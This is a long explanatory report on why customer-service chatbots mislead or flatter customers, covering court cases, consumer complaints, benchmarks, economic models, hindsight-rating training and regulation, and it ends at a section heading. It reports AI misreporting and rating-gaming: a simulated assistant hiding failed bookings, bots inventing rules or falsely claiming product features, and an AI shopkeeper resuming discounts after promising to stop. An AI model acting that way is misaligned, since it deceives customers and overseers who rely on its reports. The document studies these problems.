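A single wrong answer is seldom enough to show which pressure caused it, if either did. The simulated booking assistant learned to hide failed bookings because this earned better ratings. By contrast, public cases usually show who benefited from the mistake but hardly ever what the company rewarded.

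Complaints about reaching staff are the clearest sign of pressure to save money. 聯合新聞網's *大陸AI客服難溝通？* describes a woman in Beijing who repeatedly asked a bot for a human and got one only after she wrote that she would complain to the regulator. A person then answered within five seconds. Industry insiders say that platforms program their bots to react to words such as "complaint", and that the long detours for everyone else discourage some customers and keep the complaint figures low. If they are right, staff were available all along, and the platform withheld them until the customer became a legal risk. But the insiders are unnamed, and the five-second handover is one person's story.

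### A bereavement fare at Air Canada

The best-known case of a bot's false promise began on 11 November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada later admitted that the bot had used "misleading words", but it refused the refund.

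*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal had to find that the airline owed the customer a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that the customer reasonably relied on the statement, and that the customer lost money as a result.

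Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the bot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on its website, but Rivers answered that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. Finally, Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never supplied the relevant text.

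The airline had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the two flights would have cost at a base fare of C$380 each. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give a difference of C$670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.

On the available evidence, the bot's answer was a plain error. Nothing in the decision shows that the bot was under pressure to please or to sell. Its answer encouraged a grieving customer to book, but a carelessly written help page would have done the same. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents the answer as a case of a system filling a gap in its knowledge with something plausible, as language models do. But Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the bot worked, and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT's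 release, so it may have been a simpler program that gave prepared answers.

### Discounts, a buy-back and an invented rule

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) offers better evidence of pressure to please. For about a month, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through a workplace messaging service. Its task was to make a profit, but employees talked it into handing out discount codes and even some free goods, including a tungsten cube. When one employee questioned a staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, the model said it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

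The shop lost money, so this behaviour served the customers at the owner's expense. Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. That explanation fits the link between human ratings and agreement, but the experiment did not test it, and some customers enjoyed seeing what they could get. In a second phase, Anthropic added another model as a manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager still approved lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused, apparently because it had some of the same tendency to grant requests.

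In 2026, a British shop owner described a similar problem in an anonymous post on a legal advice forum. After a long conversation, the shop's bot had offered a customer 80% off an order worth more than £8,000. The discount pleased the customer and would have hurt the shop, so the bot wasn't protecting the company. An account like this can't show whether the customer persuaded the model or the model lost track of what it was allowed to offer.

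BMW Toronto's bot made a generous offer to a customer who doesn't seem to have pressed it for one. *Milliókat bukott saját MI-je miatt egy autókereskedés* (Vezess, 2026) reports that Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell back a used BMW X3 and told the dealership's assistant, Quinn, that the car was unreliable and undergoing a major repair. Quinn offered $27,162.79 and arranged a time to sign the contract. Giacomelli learned that Quinn was a bot only when an employee contacted him to withdraw the offer and propose $7,000 less. The dealership said that the bot should never have made an offer, but eventually bore the loss. This looks like a failure to limit what the bot could do, and one generous offer doesn't establish that it tends to please people.

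An error can also displease the customer without helping the company. In April 2025, a support bot called Sam at the coding company Cursor told a developer that each subscription now covered only one device. According to PYMNTS, the bot had invented the rule. The news had already spread on Reddit and Hacker News by the time Michael Truell, a co-founder, wrote that there was no such policy and that customers could use Cursor on several machines. A bot trained only to please would probably not have invented a restriction. An invented rule might help to close a support case, but nobody has shown that a target for closing cases played any part. The error would make just as much sense if the model lacked the right information and answered anyway.

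### Consumer complaints in China and Hong Kong

The China Consumers Association reported a notable increase in complaints about AI in the first half of 2026, mainly over broken promises, misleading answers and difficulty reaching a person. The association and its local branches handled 985,928 complaints in total during that period. Nearly 27% concerned after-sales service, according to CCPIT's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026).

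A buyer surnamed Gong paid a deposit on a used car after a bot told him that the price included the transfer and registration fees. 人民网's *人民直击｜AI客服的承诺，算数吗？* (2026) gives the price as 28,700 yuan. At the sale, an employee asked for another 1,000 yuan for the transfer. The bot's answer made the car look about 3% cheaper and may have helped secure the deposit, so it suited both the buyer and the dealer until the employee asked for the extra money. The reports don't show whether the dealer tuned its bot to win deposits or simply loaded the wrong fee schedule.

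In the other two published cases, customers couldn't reach an employee who could help, and the bots gave no pleasing answer. A man surnamed Zhou bought the wrong regional version of a game pack, and the company's bot sent him from one service account to another without connecting him to anyone who could process a refund. A woman surnamed Wang was locked out of her home with a six-month-old baby when her smart lock failed. The hotline offered only a bot, and after about 50 minutes she paid for a locksmith herself. Both companies saved the cost of an employee's time at the customer's expense. These cases are better examples of the pressure to save money than the used-car case is, although poor planning can also leave customers with no way to reach staff.

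HK01's *消委會｜客服投訴個案首三季升60% 8號風球經AI客服門票改期失敗* reports a case published by Hong Kong's Consumer Council. A customer surnamed Ngok asked a ticketing company's bot whether she could change the date of her tickets if a typhoon led to a severe storm warning. The bot said yes, so she bought three tickets for about HK$400. When the storm came, the bot could not change the date. She told it that she couldn't find a human agent, but it didn't transfer her. The company later said that she had never used the words "transfer to a human" or pressed the right button. It changed the tickets after the council stepped in.

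The original answer encouraged a sale and cost the company nothing until the storm, while the rigid handover kept the case away from staff. The company may not have intended either effect. 世界新聞網's *香港AI客服亂答 確認門票改期卻不兌現…投訴急升143%* reports that complaints involving AI customer service rose by 143% in the first nine months of 2026. Companies may also have used bots for many more conversations, so the increase doesn't show that the bots got worse.

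### Testing whether an agent keeps to policy

Public cases reach the news because something went wrong, so they can't show how often bots resist a customer who presses them. To measure that, researchers mostly use tau-bench, a set of simulated service tasks that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024. A language model plays a customer with a goal, such as moving a flight when the airline's rules forbid it. The agent has to talk to the customer, follow a written policy, and use tools that read and alter a database of bookings or orders. *MUA-RL* (2025) counts 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

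A task counts as a success only if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that the original test checks the second part by searching the replies for certain strings of text. Such a test catches an agent that pays an unauthorised refund. It could miss one that only promises the refund, as Air Canada's bot did, because the promise doesn't change the database and the replies may still contain the required text.

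A successor, tau²-bench (Barres and colleagues, 2025), covers more of this gap. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the benchmark's tasks into those in which the agent must refuse and those in which it must make a correct change. An agent that refused every request would pass the first group and fail the second, so the test penalises both excessive generosity and wrongful denial. The agent's statements must also meet conditions written in ordinary language. Tau²-bench adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer has to take some of the steps, such as changing a phone setting.

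Developers have reported large gains, as the table of their own published scores shows.

| Model | Shop | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 74% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 81.1% | 62.6% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 91.9% | – | 99.3% |

OpenAI's scores rose by about 63 points on telecom tasks but by less than 7 on airline tasks. Telecom tasks mostly involve guiding a customer through repairs, whereas airline customers often want refunds or changes that the rules forbid. The smaller gain may mean that refusing a request is harder to learn than fixing a phone. Faulty tasks could also explain it. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, reports that tau-bench still contains tasks that no agent can solve or that have more than one right outcome. It also reports that tau-bench's way of combining scores overrates some models. In a simple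 average over all tasks, the airline tasks would count for only 18% of the score.

An agent can also fail a benchmark task without breaking a promise. Anthropic described an airline task in which a distressed customer wanted to change a basic ticket, which the policy forbids. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the policy allowed an upgrade to a better cabin, where tickets could be changed. The answer was marked wrong because the benchmark's expected response was a refusal. A real airline might welcome the agent's ingenuity, or it might close the loophole.

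#### When the customer tries again

Average scores don't show how consistent an agent is, so Tau-bench also reports pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent gets right in all of k attempts. Suppose one agent always solves the same 80% of the tasks and another has an 80% chance on every task. Both score 80% on a single attempt. Over four attempts, the first still scores 80%, but the second scores 0.8⁴, or 41%. In the original 2024 tests, GPT-4o succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks.

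If a bot wrongly grants a refund in 5% of chats, a customer who opens a new chat after every refusal has about a 40% chance of getting one within ten tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A company that looked only at the average would conclude that its bot followed the policy 95% of the time.

The simulated customers may also be too easy to refuse. *PolicyGuide* mentions CRAFT (Nakash and colleagues, 2025), whose hostile customers study the policy and look for ways around it. They got agents to break the rules more often than emotional pleas or threats did. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes tau-Trait, which makes the customers impatient. According to *Lost in Simulation*, even the ordinary simulated customers are a weak substitute for people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), people and language models played the customer in the same 165 tasks,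 and their behavior differed measurably.

All of these tests treat the company's policy as correct. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this makes any departure from the policy an error by definition. An agent could earn a perfect score while enforcing a rule that treats customers unfairly or breaks consumer law. The benchmarks measure how well an agent resists pressure from the customer, but not pressure that the company has written into its policy.

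### What liability changes

If a company has to pay for its bot's false promises, the profit from making them falls. Let g be what the company gains from each misled customer, q the share of those customers who successfully claim, and L the cost of each claim. On average, the false promise pays as long as

g > q × L

The Air Canada figures show how weak this can be. Moffatt paid C$616 more in base fares than the reduced rate, and the airline had to pay C$812.02. If it had misled many customers in the same way, and they would otherwise have bought the cheaper tickets, it would have made money unless more than about 76% of them won their claims. If one in ten won, it would have collected an extra C$616 from each customer and paid back an average of about C$81.

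The calculation leaves out staff time and bad publicity, which can cost far more than one refund. It also leaves out customers like Moffatt, who said they would not have flown at the full price. A bot can also repeat one mistake to thousands of people, who can all use the same screenshot as evidence. Liability should therefore matter most for errors that are common, easy to prove and expensive enough for people to pursue.

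*Moffatt* is also a limited precedent. It was decided by a Canadian small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind courts in the United States, according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq. Nor does every wrong answer create a contract, since much depends on whether the customer's trust was reasonable. A customer has more reason to trust a bot that names a specific payment deadline inside their account than one that gives opening hours on a public page. A general warning that answers may contain errors counts for less if the company encourages serious questions and makes its staff hard to reach.

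Mondaq describes another risk, which a check for false statements would miss. A bank customer might write "I dispute this transaction" and get a polite, accurate reply, but the message never reaches the team that handles disputes. In the United States, some oral or written notices of a wrong payment start a procedure that the bank must follow. Whether a chat message does so depends on its content, the channel and the bank's procedures. A bot that treats such a message as ordinary conversation might mark the case as closed while a legal deadline is running.

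Lawmakers and consumer bodies have begun to reject the defence that Air Canada tried. California's Assembly Bill 316, signed in October 2025, bars developers from arguing in court that an AI caused harm autonomously, according to Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025). In China, the Consumers Association said in August 2026 that businesses can't excuse a bot's answers on prices, fees or after-sales service just because an algorithm generated them, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】中消協籲理性認識人工智能所提供信息屬輔助和參考，謹防誤導*. The association said that answers from general assistants don't normally count as a seller's promise, because those assistants don't speak for a particular seller.

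Companies can respond to liability by making their bots more accurate or by making them say less. After the typhoon case, reporters cited by 世界新聞網 tried the bots of several Hong Kong delivery, banking, transport and shopping companies. None gave false information, but most avoided the harder questions. Such caution protects the company and may be the truthful response when the bot lacks the information, but it helps the customer only if someone else can answer.

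Insurance is another response. Since May 2025, companies have been able to buy cover at Lloyd's of London, through a startup called Armilla, for claims by people harmed by a faulty AI product. If insurers charge more for bots that make more errors, a company with an inaccurate bot would pay higher premiums even before any customer complained. If they charge every company the same, the cover would weaken a company's incentive to make its bot more accurate.

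### The right to reach a person

California's Assembly Bill 1609 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationwide. Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026) summarizes its main duties. A business must disclose that a bot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. This would have helped Giacomelli had he been a customer in California. During business hours, the business must also offer a simple way to ask for a person. It must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or, within one business day, to give them an appointment. Once the customer is connected, no single wait should exceed 15 minutes, and the total should stay under an hour.

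Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Those penalties are much larger than most refunds, so companies have a reason to provide access to a person even for small claims. Customers can't sue under the law directly, though National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* suggests they may be able to use a violation in a claim under the state's unfair-competition law. The good-faith standard also means a company may miss a target without breaking the law.

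The Californian law relies on customers to ask for help, as someone locked out of a house would. But a customer who has just read that a refund is on its way has no reason to ask.

China's national standard on AI customer service took effect on 1 September 2026. For prices, discounts, refunds, compensation and contract changes, a bot may explain the rules and collect documents, but a member of staff or a standardised procedure must give the final confirmation, according to KBC's *China implements new national standard for AI customer service*. That requirement would have stopped a bot from settling the fees on Gong's car by itself. It might not stop a bot from misstating the rules, which was the problem at Air Canada.

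The standard also requires an automatic handover when, for example, a customer refuses to deal with the bot, someone's safety or property is in immediate danger, or the bot takes too long to reply. The bot must pass on the customer's details and the conversation history. Unwire.hk reports that 32 organisations helped draft the standard, and that it is a recommendation with no penalties of its own.

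Under the standard, bots should respond within two seconds and understand at least 85% of what customers mean, according to media reports cited by unwire.hk. The speed target is easy to meet and measure. The accuracy target is looser than it sounds, because a bot with an 85% chance of understanding each message would understand every message in a five-message conversation only 44% of the time.

Suppliers' prices can also encourage or discourage handovers. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. A business therefore doesn't pay for both the bot and the employee on the same case. But Zendesk earns its fee only when the bot finishes the conversation, so it matters who decides that a conversation is finished and whether anyone checks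 with the customer a week later.

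## When accuracy pays, and what developers and regulators do to reward it

A false answer costs a company money only if someone discovers it and reacts by leaving, complaining or suing. Economists studied a similar problem long before chatbots existed, by asking why newspapers that compete for readers would tell them anything but the truth. Two of their models give different answers because they assume readers want different things.

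### Readers who want the truth

In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro assume that readers want accurate news but can't directly observe a newspaper's quality, so they judge it partly by how plausible its reports sound. A report that contradicts a firm belief is more likely to strike them as a mistake, so a newspaper can improve its reputation by slanting its reports toward what its readers already believe.

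The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. In an invented example, a user thinks her business plan has a 70% chance of working. She considers it equally likely that the chatbot is an expert, which is always right, or an ordinary adviser, which is right 80% of the time. If the chatbot predicts success, Bayes' rule raises her estimate of the chance that it is an expert from 50% to 53%. If it predicts failure, her estimate falls to 44%.

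Suppose the chatbot is ordinary and its analysis points to failure. Given the 70% starting chance of success, failure is 63% likely. If she later learns the outcome, a correct prediction raises her estimate that the chatbot is an expert to 56%, and a wrong one lowers it to zero because experts never err. The table gives the average of her estimate, given the chatbot's analysis.

| | Predicts failure | Predicts success |
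|---|---|---|
| User never learns the outcome | 44% | 53% |
| User learns the outcome | 35% | 20% |

With these numbers, the honest prediction is better for the chatbot's reputation if the chance that she learns the outcome exceeds about 38%. This assumes that she expects chatbots to report what their analysis finds. Gentzkow and Shapiro conclude more generally that slant shrinks as customers become more likely to learn the truth independently. Competition can also help, because customers can learn the truth from a rival's report.

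### Readers who enjoy agreement

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers enjoy reports that match their beliefs but dislike heavy slant. In simplified notation, a reader's satisfaction is

value of news − c × slant² − k × (report − belief)² − price

The number c measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and k measures how much they dislike being contradicted. The report is the evidence plus the slant. Readers are most satisfied, and will pay most, when

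slant = k / (c + k) × (belief − evidence)

Suppose a user believes that a plan has an 80% chance of success, while the evidence suggests 40%. If c and k are equal, the best slant for business is 20 points toward the user's belief, so the user hears 60%. If k is a third of c, the user hears 50%. The user hears 40% only if k is zero, meaning they don't mind contradiction at all.

Competition doesn't remove this slant. If all readers share a belief, two newspapers slant exactly as much as one would, but charge less. If readers disagree, competition can make each paper slant more. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to +1, the evidence is at 0, and c equals k. A single newspaper that serves everyone reports 0. Two rivals report −0.75 and +0.75, because each slants toward a position more extreme than any reader's. They move apart because similar newspapers have to undercut each other's prices.

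In this model, newspapers slant by leaving facts out, never by inventing them. If one paper omits the bad news and the other omits the good news, a reader who buys both still gets the full story.

### Which assumptions fit AI services

There is evidence for both views of what customers want. Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that people take agreement as a sign of quality. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that participants trusted a chatbot more when it approved of their behaviour, and called it objective about as often as one that disapproved. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that people enjoy agreement, which fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that participants felt better understood by a sycophantic chatbot. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula, more slant raises satisfaction only up to a point and then lowers it, which is consistent with the evidence that users don't want more flattery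 than current chatbots give them.

Chatbots also slant by omission when they select evidence that favours the user's view. But the newspapers in the model never invent facts, whereas a service bot may report a refund that nobody has paid. A customer can't correct such a claim by filling in omitted facts.

The largest difference between newspapers and chatbots is that a newspaper prints one edition for everybody, while a chatbot can adapt its answer to each user. This resembles the case in which all readers share a belief, where Mullainathan and Shleifer find that competition leaves the slant unchanged. A second opinion also helps less, because if two chatbots both omit a plan's weaknesses, the user learns only what the less slanted one includes. People can avoid this by hiding which side they are on, as some forum users did in a study by Noshin and colleagues.

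Users also supply many of the facts. Mullainathan and Shleifer point out that a politician who chooses which facts reach the press first can strongly influence the coverage, even if newspapers then slant it toward their readers. A person who describes a quarrel to a chatbot has the same advantage, because the chatbot receives only one side. Its answer may favour that side even if the chatbot adds no slant.

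Two other assumptions fit chatbots less well. In the model, readers know roughly how slanted a newspaper is before they buy it, but chatbot users often can't tell whether the chatbot's agreement is deserved. Competition in the model also benefits readers by lowering prices, which matters little to people who already use a free assistant.

The number c can reflect a company's losses from slanting instead of the reader's taste. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that their results would be the same if slanting cost the newspaper money or damaged its reputation. In the example of the plan, tripling c from k to 3k cuts the slant from 20 points to 10. A law or the loss of a customer can therefore make a company more accurate even if users enjoy agreement as much as before.

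### How likely discovery has to be

Suppose a pleasing falsehood raises retention by 5 percentage points among customers who never discover it, but lowers it by 20 points among those who do. If q is the chance of discovery, the average change in retention is

5 × (1 − q) − 20 × q = 5 − 25q

This is positive only while q is below one fifth. The company gains 2.5 points if one customer in ten finds out, and loses 5 if four in ten do. The threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, as with the late ratings of a failed booking.

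A company sees this loss only if it measures for long enough. Suppose only a quarter of the customers who will eventually discover the falsehood do so before an A/B test ends. The test then shows a gain as long as q is below 80%. At a true q of 40%, managers would see retention rise by 2.5 points and release the version, but it would eventually lower retention by 5 points.

Liability lowers the threshold. Let each point of retention be worth $1 per customer, so that the falsehood earns $5 or loses $20. If a share r of those who discover it win compensation, and each claim costs the company C dollars, it pays while

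q < 5 / (25 + r × C)

The table uses a claim that costs $250.

| Share of discoverers who win a claim | Falsehood pays while the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 1% | 18.2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 3.3% |
| 100% | 1.8% |

Few people will pursue a small refund, so the first rows may be the most realistic for service bots. Liability also does nothing about falsehoods that nobody discovers.

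Habitual flattery is riskier than one pleasing answer. If each of ten falsehoods has a 3% chance of discovery, a customer has about a 26% chance of discovering at least one. That is above the threshold if the total gain in retention is still 5 points, but it may not be if each falsehood makes the customer a little more loyal.

Discovery doesn't always drive people away either. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people recognised a companion app's parting hint as manipulative but weren't measurably more likely to say they would quit. In such a case, the loss might be close to zero and the threshold close to 100%.

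### Ratings given after the outcome

A customer who rates a chatbot as soon as the conversation ends is partly guessing how things will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Liang and colleagues call this guessing foresight, and they propose asking for ratings in hindsight, when the rater knows the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes is slow and can expose people to harm, so their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), simulates the outcomes.

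In the main experiment, a simulated customer asked a shop assistant about three products whose features only the assistant could see. The customer then bought one or none, learned whether the purchase met its needs, compared the conversation with another, and chose the better one. Training made the assistant more likely to produce the kind of conversation the customer preferred. Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and simulated the outcomes, and the assistants were the smaller Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers trained on 10,000 comparisons for each task.

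The assistant can't improve the simulated result by describing a product too favourably, because the simulation doesn't use the assistant's description. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong. The simulation's errors may train the assistant to give bad advice, but they don't reward it for misleading the customer.

The researchers scored each purchase by how well it served the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $800 when a suitable product was available for $600 scored 0.75.

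When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but this score fell below zero, meaning customers did worse than if they had bought nothing. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, both rose. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K television, but none of the three options was 8K. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them were, while the one trained on hindsight ratings said that none were. The researchers found the same pattern in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice.

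In the test with 200 shoppers described earlier, people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings also made worse purchases.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |
| Link between people's immediate ratings and their purchase scores | None detected | Significant |

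The last row suggests that honest answers can make immediate ratings more useful. When the assistant told the truth about a product, those ratings gave some indication of how well people had chosen.

The benefits only partly carried over to other behaviour. The researchers tested Llama-3-8B on TrustLLM, a public test, before and after training it on shopping conversations.

| Version of the model | Average on hallucination tests (higher is better) | Sycophancy (lower is better) |
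|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.44 | 0.685 |
| After training on immediate ratings | 0.43 | 0.700 |
| After training on hindsight ratings | 0.50 | 0.667 |

Training on hindsight ratings noticeably improved the model's hallucination score but hardly changed its sycophancy. This is plausible, since the model learned not to misdescribe products, and customers asking about screen resolution seldom have an opinion for it to flatter.

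The human experiment was also simpler than real shopping. People chose from a few fixed questions and read replies the researchers had generated in advance. Those who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't penalise an assistant that had wrongly put them off a good product. A company that used such ratings carelessly might end up with an overcautious assistant.

For shops and airlines, real records of returns, refunds and bookings could replace the simulation. Many other questions, such as whether to end a friendship, have no later event that shows which advice was right. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with several stages would need a more adaptable method. They also used language models as raters during training, so their results don't show how many real customers would answer a survey sent later.

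### Sycophancy tests before release

Developers can also test for flattery themselves instead of waiting for customers to notice it. OpenAI had no such test in its launch checks in April 2025, but it published scores with GPT-5 that August. In conversations designed to elicit sycophancy, 14.5% of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic, compared with under 6% of GPT-5's. In early measurements on real traffic, OpenAI found that GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than the most recent GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

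Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025) reported that the Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. In these tests, one model plays a user over several turns and another grades the conversation.

Models did much worse on a harder test, in which Anthropic had newer models continue real conversations where older models had already been too agreeable. The table shows the share of cases in which each model changed course appropriately.

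| Model | Changed course appropriately |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% |

Anthropic explained that it had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which its testers sometimes found excessive. It reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. Haiku 4.5, which had the best score on this test, was therefore also the model testers were most likely to find contrary. The low scores also suggest that a model can do well in fresh conversations but still stay agreeable once a conversation has taken that direction.

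Each company wrote and ran its own test, so an OpenAI score can't be compared with an Anthropic one. Both companies have since released newer models, which could behave differently. In an independent 2026 experiment, Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. According to Prism Agenda's *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), a Korean blog post about the study, the default model had about the same effect as the validating one on how much people enjoyed the conversation and how deeply they thought about the problem. So a model may flatter less than its predecessor and still affect users in much the same way as one designed to agree.

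Test scores also don't show what a company does when honesty and growth conflict. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), written by three former US regulators, lists questions that would help establish this. Has the company run A/B tests of sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions to see which brings in more users or subscriptions? Do executives responsible for safety earn more when usage grows? Did the company know a model was sycophantic before releasing it? Internal test results and pay agreements could answer these questions.

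### Telling a model not to just agree

An operator can instruct a model not to simply agree with users, without training a new one. In a Georgia Tech simulation reported in October 2026, one such instruction reduced replies that went along with a delusion by 73.8%, according to Prism Agenda. If 20% of replies had originally done so, about 5% still would. Because the conversations were simulated, the result doesn't show whether people with real delusions would be better off, or whether they would leave for a more agreeable chatbot.

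Naveed and Fain's objective persona, which had similar instructions, gave in less often under pressure than the default persona but received lower ratings. An operator that adopted its instructions could make its service more accurate but lose users.

Instructions to disagree can also make a model wrong more often. Suppose users are right in 80% of the claims they make. A chatbot that always agrees is then right 80% of the time. Another corrects 75% of users' mistakes but also disputes 20% of their correct claims. It is right in

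0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 79%

of cases, slightly fewer than the chatbot that always agrees. To come out ahead, it would have to dispute fewer than about 19% of correct claims. A test that includes only mistaken users would give the contrary chatbot 75% and the agreeable one zero, and would miss the problem entirely.

A fair test therefore needs both users who are right and users who are wrong, preferably using similar words. The instruction given to the model also matters. Naveed and Fain's instruction allowed for new evidence and good reasons, which gives a model grounds to accept a correction, unlike an instruction to challenge everything the user says.

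### Letting users choose a personality

ChatGPT's optional personalities accommodate different preferences, but they mostly change its manner. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, tone made no difference to the effects of approval. "So it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions," said Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. A user who switches to a cooler tone may therefore get fewer compliments but just as much approval.

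Ibrahim and colleagues found that just asking a model to be warm made it less accurate in some cases. A developer can check for this by asking the same factual questions under every personality setting, and could then withdraw any that made more errors than the neutral one.

A setting that controlled how readily the model agrees would help only those who used it. In Hall and Hart's experiment, people who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies, but those who talked to the validating one enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again. If people choose by enjoyment, many will turn the challenge off, and those who most need a second opinion may be the least likely to choose one. People may also have good reasons to turn it off, since someone talking through a bad day doesn't always want an assessment.

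### American regulators turn to engagement

Governments can change companies' incentives by exposing how they profit from engagement or by making harmful designs more expensive. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions.

In its orders, the FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, approve chatbot characters, test for harm before and after release, and use what people tell their chatbots. It was mainly concerned about children and teenagers. Some of its questions resemble Georgetown Law's, but the FTC can compel companies to answer. It issued the orders under a power meant for broad studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose, so the companies had to supply information but did not have to change their products.

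The FTC opened a separate investigation in 2026. The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the agency is examining whether AI companies broke laws against unfair and deceptive practices. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency's demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The investigation began over concerns other than flattery, but those laws also prohibit misleading claims about what a product can do.

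State attorneys general have addressed sycophancy more directly. In a letter dated 9 December 2025, they warned AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". According to MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech*, the signatories came from 41 states and the District of Columbia, and they linked chatbots to deaths including a murder-suicide in Connecticut and the suicides of two teenagers.

The letter went to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the makers of several companion apps. The Pennsylvania Attorney General, who helped lead the group, lists safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings among the letter's requests. The officials asked companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026. Under a recall procedure, a company would have to be able to withdraw a model that behaved dangerously, as a carmaker must with a faulty car. The letter wasn't binding, but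 attorneys general can sue under their own states' laws.

Eight of them did so on 14 October 2026, when Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. West Virginia's attorney general had also helped lead the group behind the letter. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states mainly argue that OpenAI built ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence.

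According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI made misleading claims about safety and created a public nuisance. They want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, as well as penalties, damages and the profits they say OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI responded that it has built age-specific protections that many other products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break.

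Recovering profits would affect incentives differently from ordinary compensation. In the discovery example, compensation adds to the $20 loss, while an order to hand over profits also takes away the $5 gain. But the states still have to show that the company broke the law. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes the core allegation as marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable people to serious risks. Because that approach depends partly on what OpenAI told the public, it may be harder to use against a company that makes few promises about safety, even if its chatbot flatters people just as much.

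The amounts at stake can be large. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June 2026, and dozens of private plaintiffs are also suing the company.

### Rules for companion chatbots

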